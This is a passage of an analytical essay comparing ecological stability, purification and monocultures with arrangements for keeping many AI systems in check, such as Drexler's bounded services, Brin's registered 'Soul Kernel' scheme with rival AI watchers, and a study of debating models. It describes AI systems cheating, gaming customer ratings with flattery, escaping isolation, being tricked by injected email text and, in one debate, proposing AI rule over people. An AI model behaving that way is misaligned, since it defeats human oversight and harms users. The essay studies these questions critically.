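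By this measure, the 16-species plots were about 70 per cent more stable than plots with a single species. But the numbers of each individual species varied more from year to year in plots with more species. The earlier 207 plots had shown the same pattern. May himself had suggested in a 1973 book that whole ecosystems would be steadier than the populations in them, but according to Tilman, other ecologists overlooked the remark.

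Both results follow largely from arithmetic. In the 2006 experiment, the variance of a species' mass over time rose with its average mass to the power 1.6. Take one species that fills a plot, and compare it with sixteen that each have a sixteenth of the mass:

1. Each of the sixteen has a variance 16^1.6, or about 84, times smaller than that of the single species.
2. If they vary independently, their variances add up to 16/84, or 0.19, of the original. The standard deviation of the total is the square root of that, 0.44, so the total is about 2.3 times as stable.
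3. The standard deviation of each species is √84, or about 9, times smaller, but its mass is 16 times smaller. Relative to its own size, each species therefore swings about 1.7 times as much as before.

Tilman calls this the *portfolio effect*, after spreading money over many investments. The measured gain of 70 per cent is smaller than the calculated 130 per cent, probably because the real species were not equally abundant and did not vary independently.

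The researchers found that greater growth in the diverse plots was a second cause. From 2001 to 2005, plots with 16 species had 180 per cent more plant mass than single-species plots. A higher average raises the stability score even if the swings do not shrink. Together, the two figures imply that the swings in the diverse plots were smaller relative to the average but perhaps 1.6 times as large in grams. The relative swing is a sensible measure for a farmer who wants a dependable amount of hay, but it would be a poor one for a quantity whose peaks do harm.

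The Cedar Creek researchers also tested a third possible cause, which was that richer plots have stronger compensation, where one species expands when another shrinks. Compensation was not stronger in richer plots, so the extra stability came from averaging and higher growth. This limits Cedar Creek's relevance to the ecological argument, which is about members that hold one another back, because the experiment tested the effect of having many different plants and not of having many predators.

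Other evidence is more mixed. In a separate experiment that Tilman and colleagues discuss, an eight-week artificial drought reduced plant mass by about the same proportion in species-rich and species-poor plots. *Species richness effects on grassland recovery from drought* notes that studies of extreme weather have reached conflicting conclusions about whether diversity helps grassland resist it or recover from it. The Cedar Creek researchers weeded their plots three or four times a year to keep the intended species in place. In a long-term experiment without weeding, diverse plots were sometimes stable and sometimes not, so the 70 per cent figure may not apply to a community that has to maintain its own diversity.

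Even so, the evidence as a whole suggests that more diverse plant communities usually have a steadier total biomass. Fewer studies have tested entire food webs. McCann describes one from the Serengeti in which five of seven measures of stability rose with diversity and two showed no relationship.

### Why adding members stops helping

The portfolio calculation assumed that species vary independently, but plants in one field share the same weather. To see what this does, take *n* parts that each have variance *v*, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. (A correlation of 0 means that they vary independently, and 1 means that they move in step.) The variance of their sum contains *n* terms equal to *v*, one for each part, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms equal to ρ*v*, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

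variance of the average = ρ*v* + (1 − ρ)*v*/*n*

Adding more parts shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first, so the variance never falls below ρ*v*. The table gives the typical swing of the average (its standard deviation) as a percentage of the swing of one part.

| Number of parts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 50 | 57 | 79 |
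| 16 | 25 | 40 | 73 |
| 100 | 10 | 33 | 71 |
| no limit | 0 | 32 | 71 |

With a correlation of 0.1, which most people would call low, the average of a million parts is no steadier than the average of ten independent ones. At 0.5, it is no steadier than the average of two. Past a certain number of parts, the average becomes steadier only if the parts become less correlated or less variable.

A negative correlation would be better still. Two parts that always move in opposite directions cancel completely. But sixteen parts can't all move opposite to one another. The lowest correlation that every pair among *n* parts can share is −1/(*n* − 1), or about −0.07 for sixteen. This may help explain why compensation added so little in the richer plots. Across the 207 plots at Cedar Creek, the covariances were negative on average and offset about a fifth of the variance. As diversity rose, they became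 more negative in one of the four fields and less negative in the other three.

Species or share prices may also be correlated differently in a crisis than in ordinary years. During the 1988 drought, some species at Cedar Creek became more abundant than ever while others declined, which helped keep the total up. But share prices often fall together in a crash, so a portfolio that looked diversified in calm years can turn out to hold many assets exposed to the same risk.

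The formula also applies only to averages and totals, where one member's good year makes up for another's bad year. It doesn't apply when a single member's failure does harm that the others' success can't undo.

### The starfish and the Nile perch

Two famous cases, one of a predator removed and one of a predator added, bear more directly on whether predators prevent runaway growth.

In June 1963 the zoologist Robert Paine began keeping starfish off a stretch of rocky shore, about 8 metres long and 2 metres from top to bottom, at Mukkaw Bay in Washington State. *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity* (Paine, 1966) reports that barnacles had taken over 60 to 80 per cent of the space by September. By the next June, mussels and goose barnacles were crowding them out, and most of the algae were disappearing for lack of room. The number of species fell from 15 to 8, while a neighbouring stretch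 that kept its starfish looked the same as before.

The starfish had prevented this by eating the species that would otherwise have outcompeted the others for space. Another predator, a snail that eats barnacles, did not take over this role. It became 10 to 20 times as common in the stretch cleared of starfish, with no apparent effect on diversity. Paine thought this was because a snail drills into one barnacle at a time and leaves the empty shell on the rock, whereas a starfish removes 20 to 60 at once and opens up bare space.

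This was a preliminary experiment on a single stretch of shore. Lafferty and Suchanek point out that Paine counted only the species that live on the rock itself, which leaves out the many smaller animals that shelter in and between the shells of a thick mussel bed. Later surveys at nearby Tatoosh Island found about 45 species in total where starfish kept the mussels down, and more than 300 where mussels had taken over. So removing the starfish reduced the diversity of the species competing for rock but raised the diversity of the community as a whole. Paine's result still supports the claim that a predator can stop one species from taking over. Other ecologists often cite it for the broader claim that predators increase diversity in general, which it doesn't support.

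In the 1950s people introduced the Nile perch, a large predatory fish, to Lake Victoria in East Africa. The lake held hundreds of species of small fish called cichlids, most of them found nowhere else. McCann reports that the introduction set off ecological changes that led to a cascade of cichlid extinctions. Pollution and fishing were also changing the lake, so the perch may not have been the only cause, but few biologists doubt that it was a major one. The variety of fish in the lake did not protect them, which counts against Elton's view that diverse communities resist invaders.

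A predator in Volterra's equations starves once it has eaten most of its prey, but the Nile perch had other food. As the cichlids declined, it ate shrimps and its own young, so it stayed numerous enough to keep killing the remaining cichlids. MacArthur had expected alternative food to protect rare species because he assumed predators would leave them alone. That works if the predator switches away from rare prey, but if it keeps eating them whenever it meets them, the alternative food can sustain enough predators to drive them extinct. McCann mentions a laboratory experiment with a similar result, in which a second, easily eaten prey species fed the predator so well that the community became less stable.

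The starfish and its prey had also lived together for a very long time, while the cichlids had no experience of a predator like the perch. McCann says that most introduced species do little damage, but occasionally one transforms the whole ecosystem. The typical result is therefore a poor way to judge the risk of adding a predator.

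## Does purifying or concentrating something make it more dangerous?

The second premise of the ecological argument is that purifying or concentrating something removes the limits on it. Uranium fits this almost literally, because natural uranium is mostly a material that stops the chain reaction.

### Uranium

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. A uranium-235 nucleus readily splits when a neutron hits it, releasing two or three more neutrons that can split other nuclei. The physicist Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that nearly all the rest of natural uranium is uranium-238, which usually absorbs neutrons without splitting.

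If each split causes an average of *k* further splits, 1,000 splits per round become 1,000 × *k*^*n* after *n* rounds. After 100 rounds, that is about 370 if *k* is 0.99, about 2,700 if *k* is 1.01, and about 4 × 10^20 if *k* is 1.5. In a bomb, 100 rounds take roughly a millionth of a second, far too little time for any outside check to respond.

Enrichment raises *k* by removing uranium-238. The last column of the table uses Holdren's figures for the work needed to reach 93 per cent enrichment, which weapon designers reportedly prefer.

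| Uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-238 atoms for each uranium-235 atom | Work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.7% | 142 | none |
| Typical reactor fuel | 5% | 19 | 71% |
| Iran's most enriched stock before the June 2025 strikes | 60% | 0.67 | 97% |
| Weapons | 93% | 0.08 | 100% |

Making reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium, because it removes most of the uranium-238. The percentage of uranium-235 in reactor fuel is still much closer to that of natural uranium than to that of a weapon, so the percentage alone is a poor guide to how soon someone could have weapons material.

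Whether uranium can sustain a chain reaction depends on its amount and surroundings as well as its purity. In a small lump of even very pure uranium-235, too many neutrons escape through the surface to sustain one. A Canadian reactor design sustains one in natural uranium by surrounding it with heavy water, which slows the neutrons without absorbing many. Reactor operators keep *k* close to 1 with rods that absorb neutrons, which restores some of the limit that enrichment removed.

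### Coca and cocaine

*Coca leaf* (2025), a draft evidence review by the World Health Organization, reports that coca leaf contains between 0.11 and 1.02 per cent cocaine by dry weight. A gram of pure cocaine is therefore the amount in roughly 100 to 900 grams of dried leaf. The review found no reports of fatal overdoses from traditional use of the leaf, whereas refined cocaine kills many people every year.

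Extraction does not change the cocaine molecule, so the difference must come from how people take it. Someone who chews coca leaves absorbs the drug slowly and can fit only so many leaves in their mouth, while smoking or injecting refined cocaine can get a large dose to the brain within seconds. The review also notes that high-dose coca extracts may act like cocaine in animals, as one would expect if dose were the main cause. Other things differ too, such as the customs around chewing and the criminal trade around the powder, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of purity.

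International law nevertheless puts the coca leaf in the same strict category as cocaine. WHO (2026) reports that its experts saw no significant public health risk in chewing the leaf or drinking coca tea, but recommended keeping the controls because people can easily and profitably turn the leaf into cocaine. WOLA, a human rights organisation that works on Latin America, points out that this abandons the original 1950s justification that chewing coca was itself harmful and addictive. Governments similarly watch low-enriched uranium because of what someone could make from it.

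### Maize that shared one trait

In 1970 a fungal disease called southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 16 per cent of the US maize crop, a loss of around $8 billion in today's money. An estimated 85 to 90 per cent of the crop carried a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. (Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a plant inherits it from its mother.) Plants with the trait produce no working pollen, so seed companies could cross two varieties without paying people to pull off the pollen-bearing tassels. They had used it widely since the early 1960s. Then a new race of the fungus appeared that was especially damaging to these plants.

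There had been an earlier warning from another disease, yellow leaf blight. As University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) recounts, the female plants in some crossing fields were badly blighted, while the male plants were little affected. The female plants had the Texas cytoplasm. Two researchers then planted maize lines that were genetically identical except for the cytoplasm at an experiment station, and only the plants with the Texas cytoplasm were susceptible. This controlled test is much better evidence of a shared weakness than a comparison of different farms.

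AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* quotes the plant pathologist Art Hooker, who wrote in the spring of 1970 that the corn hybrids varied genetically because breeders used many different inbred lines. But that variation was in the nucleus, and the fungus exploited the cytoplasm, so counting the hybrids on sale would not have revealed the crop's vulnerability.

Farmers lost only about 18 per cent of the maize that shared the weakness, assuming all the losses fell on that maize. The Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) compared each county's yield with what earlier years would have predicted, and found that yields fell sharply in the south-east but held steady or rose in the north and west. The epidemic lasted only one year. Seed companies went back to removing tassels by hand, which they could do because they still had lines with normal cytoplasm that served as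 a buffer, though nobody had kept them for that purpose.

Textbooks often present the epidemic as a blunder by breeders who ignored the dangers of uniformity, but *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* calls it an unlucky consequence of an advance that made seed production more efficient. Both views may be partly right. The breeders could not have known that this fungus would appear, but because they had put one trait in nearly nine-tenths of the crop, any fungus that attacked plants with that trait would have an enormous number of hosts.

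### Spruce

*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells the political scientist James Scott's account of how German foresters, from the eighteenth century, replaced mixed woodland with rows of timber trees. Timber production and revenue rose, and the method became the world standard for a century. But clearing the undergrowth removed the habitat of birds and insects and degraded the soil, and the forests became more vulnerable to disease and storms. The damage became visible only after several generations.

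Wegler, Thonfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Tree species–specific forest canopy cover loss in Germany (2018–2024)*, used satellite images to map tree canopy loss. Forests dominated by spruce lost 18.6 per cent of their area, those dominated by pine 7.4 per cent, and those dominated by beech or oak about 1 per cent. Drought had weakened the spruces' resin, their main defence against bark beetles, and the beetles multiplied. In eight German states, the volume of beetle-damaged timber after the drought years of 2018–2020 was 189 times the average for 1998–2017, according to data from the Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency.

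It is tempting to attribute all this to monoculture, and the Thünen Institute, a federal research body, does say that pure spruce stands are particularly susceptible to beetles and storms. But several figures suggest that uniformity was only part of the cause:

- Spruce forests lost 77 per cent of their area in the state of Saxony-Anhalt and 59 per cent in North Rhine-Westphalia, but only 7 per cent in Bavaria.
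- Pine forests lost less than spruce forests even though they are more uniform. Riedel (2024), in *Results of the 2022 National Forest Inventory*, reports that 61 per cent of pine forest is mixed, compared with 75 per cent of spruce forest. (The beetles may have raised the spruce figure by killing pure stands.)

Wegler and colleagues argue that the main weakness was planting spruce where the climate doesn't suit it. A mixture of species that all suffered from drought might not have done much better. The satellite figures include planned felling and miss scattered dead trees, which probably makes beech and oak look healthier than they are.

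### A software update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million of its customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch within its program, where one part expected 21 pieces of data but another supplied only 20. The mismatch had done no harm since the program's release in February, because every earlier update allowed anything in the 21st place and the program never had to read it. The July update made the program check the 21st place, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read a value that did not exist.

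Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit less than 1 per cent of Windows machines, so by that measure this was hardly a monoculture. It caused so much disruption because many of those machines belonged to organisations that run critical services. The danger of a shared weakness therefore depends on what relies on the affected members as well as how many there are.

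Computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they did not use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. Bill Hilf, the technology executive who wrote the GeekWire piece on AI and ecosystems, notes that Southwest Airlines was largely unaffected because it did not use CrowdStrike. He adds that CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, though recovery took days.

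CrowdStrike added checks on the number of inputs, gave customers more control over when updates arrive, and began releasing updates in stages, with a pause after each to look for problems. Its remedies did not include more variety. If it had sent the July update to 1 per cent of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging gives feedback time to work before a fault reaches everyone, but it catches only faults that show up during the pause. It would not have caught the fault in the February program, which had no effect until five months later.

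### Three kinds of danger

The cases have different causes, so they call for different remedies.

| Case | Main source of danger | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Refined cocaine | Higher dose, taken faster | Smaller or slower doses |
| Weapons uranium | Loss of a natural limit | Mixing uranium-238 back in |
| Maize in 1970 | Shared weakness | More than one kind of cytoplasm |
| German spruce | Shared weakness and unsuitable sites | Other species that suit the site |
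| CrowdStrike update | Shared weakness, triggered everywhere at once | Staged updates and some different systems |

Dilution can help show whether a danger comes from concentration or from uniformity. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme, and American power stations used the result as fuel. Diluting cocaine also makes each gram less dangerous. But spreading the same maize plants over twice as many fields would have left every plant just as susceptible to disease, because the crop needed genetically different plants.

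The cases also differ in what gets out of control. In a nuclear explosion, the chain reaction happens in the purified uranium itself, whereas in the maize fields and spruce forests, the fungus and beetles multiplied and attacked the uniform plants. AI could fail in either way. A misaligned system that escaped its limits would resemble the uranium, while a popular model with a security flaw would resemble the maize, because the threat would come from whoever exploited the flaw.

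The second premise holds for uranium and, more loosely, for cocaine, which lacks the bulk that limits how much leaf a person can chew. Monocultures are dangerous for a different reason. They make it more likely that the whole crop fails at once, even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose each of ten maize varieties has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year. Farmers lose 5 per cent of their crop on average whether they all plant one variety or plant equal amounts of all ten. But the whole crop fails one year in twenty with one variety, and about one year in ten trillion with ten that fail independently. In practice uniformity probably raises the average loss too, because a disease spreads more easily when most plants can catch it.

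### What purity is good for

Purification also removes dangers. The strongest coca leaf in the WHO review contained about nine times as much cocaine as the weakest, so a fixed weight of leaf could deliver very different doses. That variation would be intolerable in a medicine with a narrow safety margin. Doctors used to treat heart patients with powdered foxglove leaf, which varied in strength from plant to plant and can stop the heart if a patient takes too much. The purified drug digoxin also has a narrow margin, but a doctor can prescribe it in millionths of a gram and measure how much is in the patient's blood. Purified cocaine became the first modern local anaesthetic in 1884, when the eye surgeon Karl Koller used it in solution.

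Vaccines are an even clearer example. Between 1908 and 1921, Albert Calmette and Camille Guérin grew a single strain of cattle tuberculosis through 230 successive cultures until it no longer caused the disease. The result, BCG, is still the standard tuberculosis vaccine. They could not have done this with a mixture of strains, because the harmful ones might have survived alongside the weakened one. Impurity made the vaccine deadly in 1930, when a laboratory in the German city of Lübeck accidentally contaminated its BCG with a dangerous strain and more than 70 of about 250 vaccinated infants died.

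A concentrated hazard can also be easier to guard, as long as the guards know where it is and have control of it. About 5,800 kilograms of natural uranium yield 25 kilograms of weapons uranium, which as solid metal would fill little more than a one-litre bottle. A government can put its whole stock in a few vaults, count it and post guards. But a small stock is also easier to steal or hide. Holdren writes that Iran had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the 2025 strikes, according to a leaked report by international inspectors, and that nobody can say publicly how much of it is still accessible.

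Concentrating dangerous material is an advantage only compared with spreading the same material among many sites. Natural uranium in the ground is very dispersed, yet it needs little guarding because nobody can make a bomb from it without a large enrichment effort. For AI, the corresponding comparison is between one powerful system in a single secure data centre and equally powerful systems spread across a hundred. A thief can also copy an AI model and leave the original in place, so counting the stock would not reveal the theft.

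### Three meanings of "concentrated AI"

People who warn against concentrated AI may mean a system trained hard towards one objective, one model copied into millions of uses, or control of AI by a few organisations.

*Hard training towards one objective* is the closest to purification. Suppose a company trains a customer-service AI only to raise customer ratings. Better answers can raise the average rating from 3 to at most 4 out of 5, while flattery and undeserved refunds can raise it from 4 to 5. If better answers are easier to learn, light training will mostly improve the answers, and harder training will mostly add flattery and undeserved refunds. Schmer-Galunder compares such narrow optimisation to the foresters' pursuit of timber, where the gains also came first.

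How much harm this does depends on the objective. A chess program trained only to win is harmless, because its users want it to win and it can only move pieces. Training a system to write proofs that a computer checks is also fairly safe in this respect, since a false proof receives no reward. The danger arises when the score leaves out something important that the system can affect.

*Copying one model into millions of uses* creates the maize problem. If a certain sentence in an email can trick one copy into revealing private data, it can probably trick the others. But copying also lets the developer correct a fault everywhere with a single update. Using several models helps only if their weaknesses differ, and experiments are needed to find out whether today's models differ enough. Hilf distinguishes dependence on one model from dependence on one provider or one training process. A hospital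 could use three very different models and still lose all of them if they ran in the same company's data centre and it failed.

Control of AI by a few organisations can be dangerous even if the AI has no faults. A system that does exactly what its owner wants gives that owner power over everyone else, which the owner could abuse. But having few owners may also make AI easier to inspect and guard, as it does with uranium, so people disagree about who should hold the most powerful systems.

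A measure meant to reduce one kind of concentration can have no effect on the others or make them worse. The table lists the likely effects of five measures.

| Measure | Hard training on one objective | Many copies of one model | Control by a few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the system on several things and train it less hard | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Release updates in stages | Little effect | Helps with faults that show up quickly | No effect |
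| Keep a different model as a backup | No effect | Helps | Helps only if another organisation controls it |
| Publish the model so that anyone can run it | No effect | May make it worse | Helps |
| Split a large developer into competing companies | May make it worse | Helps only if they train different models | Helps |

Publishing a good model takes some power away from its developer, but if thousands of companies build on it, they all inherit its weaknesses. Splitting up a developer could make hard training worse if the new companies compete for the same customer ratings. A government that required every hospital to use one carefully tested model might get a system with a better objective than any hospital would have chosen, but a flaw the tests missed would affect all of them.

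## How has the picture been applied to a world of many AI systems?

Several writers have described worlds in which many AI systems restrain one another. Eric Drexler would limit what each system does, David Brin would reward systems for exposing one another, Hector Zenil and colleagues would rely on differences between systems, and Audrey Tang would give each community its own system. Any such arrangement works only if someone or something notices misconduct, has a reason to act on it and can stop the offender.

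### A disagreement at Oxford

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks until it closed in 2024, disagreed about whether an ecology of superintelligences with conflicting goals would make bad AIs behave well or good ones behave badly. Stuart Armstrong, who worked there, described the disagreement in reply to a comment on his post *The Evil AI Overlord List* (2012), which offered joke tips to an AI bent on destroying humanity. The commenter thought such an ecology would make a better story. Armstrong thought the disagreement probably wasn't informative, because his colleagues' views matched their political opinions on free markets and competition. The post is from November 2012, but his reply has no clear date.

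Cheating can die out or spread in the same population of AI systems, depending on how many cheat at the start. Suppose each of 1,000 systems cheats whenever it expects to gain by it. Cheating brings in 10 units a year, a system that is caught loses 100, and the watchers can catch 20 a year. If 50 systems are cheating, each has a 40 per cent chance of being caught and an expected loss of 40 units, so they stop. If 400 are cheating, each has only a 5 per cent chance and an expected loss of 5 units, so honest systems start to cheat too. The tipping point is 200 cheats, where the expected loss equals the gain. Like water fleas, which can eat only so much, the watchers can control a small outbreak but not a large one.

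### AI as bounded services

The institute published Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2019, several years before ChatGPT. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that companies could build very capable AI as a growing range of services rather than as a single agent with long-term aims of its own. Each service would do a particular kind of task within set limits on time and resources. Together, the services could eventually do whatever a superintelligent agent could, including the research that leads to better services.

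Suppose a city wants a new bridge. One AI service draws up twenty designs, another simulates how they bear loads, and a third looks for breaches of the safety rules. Officials then choose a design. The third service reports breaches because its developers trained it to do only that, and it gains nothing if the bridge is built. If the design service keeps producing faulty bridges, the city replaces it. The design service could still hide a flaw that the other two can't detect. Drexler also had to consider whether such services might collude.

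Drexler's picture has proved partly accurate. Companies sell AI as a service, and many use one AI system to check another's work. But they use the same few general models for translation, programming and legal research, and they increasingly give AI agents long tasks with broad access to computers. Customers may prefer an agent with few limits because it needs less supervision, and Drexler's arrangement doesn't stop a developer from selling them one.

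### Rivals that report one another

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, an essay from around 2017, Brin proposes that powerful AI systems police one another. He observes that nature has recovered from many disasters of runaway reproduction through negative feedback, which he identifies with competition. If people fear that one AI will become too powerful, he argues, they should give it rivals that are just as clever and have an interest in stopping it. The rivals must be independent, roughly equal and rewarded for holding one another to account. People might also keep some influence, because an AI could gain an edge over its rivals by allying with humans.

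Brin admits this would be difficult to set up, but thinks people have learned how from markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. Brin (2026) still gives rivalry between lawyers, businesses, philosophers and scientists as the model.

"Competition" is a misleading name for Brin's proposal, in which one AI system gains by catching another. This is closer to predation, and in the ecological models, predators rather than mere competitors stabilized a community. Two AI systems that only compete for customers might both cut corners on safety.

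His human examples show that rivals can leave errors alone for years if nobody rewards them for looking. Lawyers look for weaknesses in the other side's case because clients pay them to. Scientists have less reason to check one another's results, because journals and universities mostly reward new findings. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published experiments and found a statistically significant effect in 36 per cent of the repeats, compared with 97 per cent of the originals.

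#### Names and kernels

By 2023 Brin had a more detailed plan. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023), he complains that nearly everyone imagines AI as a corporate slave, an ever-expanding blob or a single all-powerful machine. In his WIRED essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism, respectively. None of the three makes accountability easy. Nobody can say which part of a blob did something, and a single all-powerful machine has no equal to accuse it.

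The essay therefore proposes that every AI above some level of ability should have a registered name and a "Soul Kernel", a core of the program that stays in one particular piece of hardware. Most of the AI's work could happen elsewhere. The scheme would work like this:

1. Before dealing with an AI, a customer or another AI contacts its kernel to confirm its identity.
2. Rival AIs look for misconduct. Brin expects that only they will be quick enough to spot it, and does not think people need to define every offence in advance.
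3. An AI that exposes wrongdoing receives a reward, such as memory, processing power or access to physical resources.
4. An offender can lose its kernel through a legal process, or because the owner of the computer disowns it. Unless it finds another trusted host or offers a better version of itself, others refuse to do business with it.

Weaker AIs would not need kernels, but a stronger AI that has one would have to vouch for them.

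The scheme's main advantage is speed. Feedback can limit growth only if it arrives within a few doubling times, and a rival AI might respond in seconds where a regulator would take years. But someone still has to decide whether an accusation is true, and Brin declines to specify how. Using human judges would bring back the delay, and using AIs instead would require some way to check them.

The court could also be very busy. Suppose 10 of 1,000 AIs are cheating, and a rival's monitoring flags 9 of them along with 50 of the 990 honest ones. Only 9 of the 59 suspicions, or 15 per cent, are correct. If a correct accusation earns 10 units and a wrong one carries no penalty, the rival will report all 59. If the penalty is more than 1.8 units, the rival would lose more than it gains by reporting them all, so it will either keep quiet or look for better evidence. The scheme needs a penalty for false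 accusations, but too large a penalty would discourage true ones.

Rewarding watchers with processing power can also make them unequal, although the scheme depends on their staying roughly equal. If the best watcher's capacity grows by 5 per cent a month and its rivals' by 2 per cent, after three years it will be almost three times as powerful as they are. Rewards that expire after a few months would do less damage.

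Refusing to do business with an AI punishes it only if it needs respectable partners. An AI that steals computing time or works for criminals can get resources elsewhere, just as the Nile perch in Lake Victoria had another source of food.

Registration also assumes a stable individual to register. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that AIs can copy, split and merge at will, and that a "single" agent today is often a group of instances based on several models. Suppose a registered AI runs 10,000 copies of itself and one of them commits fraud. Contacting the kernel would confirm that the AI is registered, but not which copy acted or whether someone had tampered with that copy. Shutting down the kernel might stop all 10,000, which would be sensible if they shared the fault but excessive if one customer had tricked one copy.

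#### The 2026 book

In an update posted in May, two months after *AIlien Minds* (2026) came out, Brin argued against relying on isolation. If people lock AIs inside disconnected computers, he reasons, evolution will favour the few that get out, and all later AIs will descend from them. He would rather reward AIs for becoming accountable individuals.

This is only partly convincing. Natural selection favours escapees if they can copy themselves and pass on whatever helped them escape, but a locked-up AI that never gets out leaves no descendants. The same selection would act on Brin's scheme, since an AI that avoids registration avoids its burdens. For the scheme to work, staying registered would have to benefit an AI more than avoiding registration.

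According to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin now wants a mandatory digital licence for every agent, and "white hat" AIs to fight the bad ones. This is stricter than the 2023 version, in which weaker AIs needed only a sponsor. The new proposal might therefore rely more on law, although Brin doubted in his WIRED essay that regulation alone could keep up.

Brin also doubts that people could agree to stop AI research. In an excerpt from the book, published by Metro Silicon Valley as *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, he accepts that the 1975 moratorium on some genetic engineering worked. But there were few important laboratories then, and they were well known and open about their work. He sees no prospect of those conditions in AI.

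The WIRED essay likens generative AI to an invasive species spreading through an ecosystem of computers and "billions of impressionable human minds". A chapter of *AIlien Minds* is about nature's old ecosystem and the new ones people are building. Data centres resemble plants, because they turn electricity into computing power much as plants turn sunlight into sugar. The AI systems that use this power resemble grazers, and the ones that catch wrongdoers resemble predators.

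But a predator gets its energy from its prey, whereas Brin's watchers get theirs from whoever pays the rewards. People can therefore pay more when misconduct increases, a control that no wild ecosystem has. However, the checks fail if the payer runs out of money or is the one misbehaving.

### Agents that disagree

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, April 2026) proposes relying on differences between AI systems instead of rewards. It calls for a population of agents with partly overlapping goals, each only partly aligned with people. If one agent becomes extreme, the others are supposed to argue against it or side with whichever agents are closest to human interests.

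#### The impossibility argument

The case for this approach begins with the *halting problem*. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every possible computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. An earlier version of the paper, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, applies the result to AI:

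1. Take any program, and imagine an AI agent that runs it in the background.
2. If the program stops, the agent settles on one answer for good. If the program never stops, the agent keeps changing its answers.
3. A procedure that could tell whether any given agent will settle could therefore also tell whether any given program will stop.
4. Turing proved that no such procedure exists. So none can tell, for every agent, whether its behaviour will settle.

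The steps are valid, but the researchers' conclusion that perfect alignment is unattainable is much stronger than what they prove. The proof rules out a single test that works for every possible agent, but developers might still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe in some respect, just as programmers can prove that many particular programs stop. Developers could also restrict themselves to agents they can check. Settling is also different from being aligned, because an agent might settle on a harmful answer or alternate forever between two harmless ones.

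The same reasoning applies to a population, since no procedure can tell for every set of agents whether they will keep one another in check. The 2025 version says that people can always steer AIs or find AI allies because it is impossible to align AIs with one another. This does not follow, because AIs might still agree even if no one can prove that they will.

It also argues that if the agents are independent, the chance of all of them turning harmful at the same time falls exponentially as their number grows. But the chance that at least one turns harmful rises with their number, so having a variety of agents helps only if the others can stop any that do.

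#### The debates

To see how differing agents affect one another, the researchers had AI models debate ten ethical questions, on subjects such as euthanasia, free speech and factory farming. One was about the most effective way to stop the exploitation of nature, "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". There were two groups, one made up mainly of commercial models and the other of open models, which anyone can download. The models took turns until a debate reached 50 comments, became repetitive or lasted 45 minutes. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments.

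One version had four roles. A conservation advocate put nature first, a technological optimist proposed advanced technology, a human advocate tried to minimise harm to people, and an "unconstrained problem solver" cared only about efficiency.

The researchers also added provocateurs to push the others towards extremes. In the commercial group, the provocateur was a human expert on AI ethics, whose instructions suggested promoting extreme utilitarian views or questioning the intrinsic value of human life. In the open group, the models Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama played this role. Mistral-OpenOrca made aggressive contrarian arguments, and TinyLlama proposed that AI should govern people to enforce ecological balance.

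| | Commercial group | Open group |
|---|---|---|
| Provocateurs | One human | Two AI models |
| Clusters of similar comments, at the peak | 5 | More than 12 |
| Changes of opinion | Few | Many |
| Model the provocateurs influenced most | LLaMA | openchat |

The commercial models often disagreed with the human provocateur but stayed polite. Several open models opposed TinyLlama's proposals, but only Qwen notably opposed Mistral-OpenOrca. Qwen and dolphin-phi also agreed with the two provocateurs more than the other models did.

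Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that the open models' variety makes their population more resilient. But they did not measure resilience separately, and the two groups differed in their provocateurs as well as their models. In the 2025 version, they acknowledge that having two provocateurs probably contributed to the open group's greater variety. Models that a provocateur can easily sway also seem poorly suited to restraining extreme agents. The clearest restraint in these debates came from models that held their position.

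King's College London adds that the commercial models' rigidity would make them harder to correct if they were already off course. The worry is reasonable, but the results come from attempts to push models towards extremes, not to bring an extreme model back.

The study is also unclear about which models it used. The methods section of the 2025 version lists ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LLaMA and Grok, but the results section discusses ChatGPT, Grok-2, Gemini, LLaMA and Mistral. The study counts LLaMA as proprietary, although Meta let people download it. All these models are much weaker than today's best, so the results may not apply to current systems.

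The measure of opinion change was rough too. The researchers gave each comment a stability score, based 40 per cent on its meaning, 30 per cent on its complexity and 30 per cent on its emotional tone. They counted a change of opinion when the score fell below a threshold, which varied by topic between 0.3 and 0.7. If a model repeated its view in a much angrier tone, it might score 0.9 for meaning, 0.9 for complexity and 0 for tone. The total would be 0.63, which would apparently count as a change of opinion on a topic with a threshold of 0.7.

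#### From talk to action

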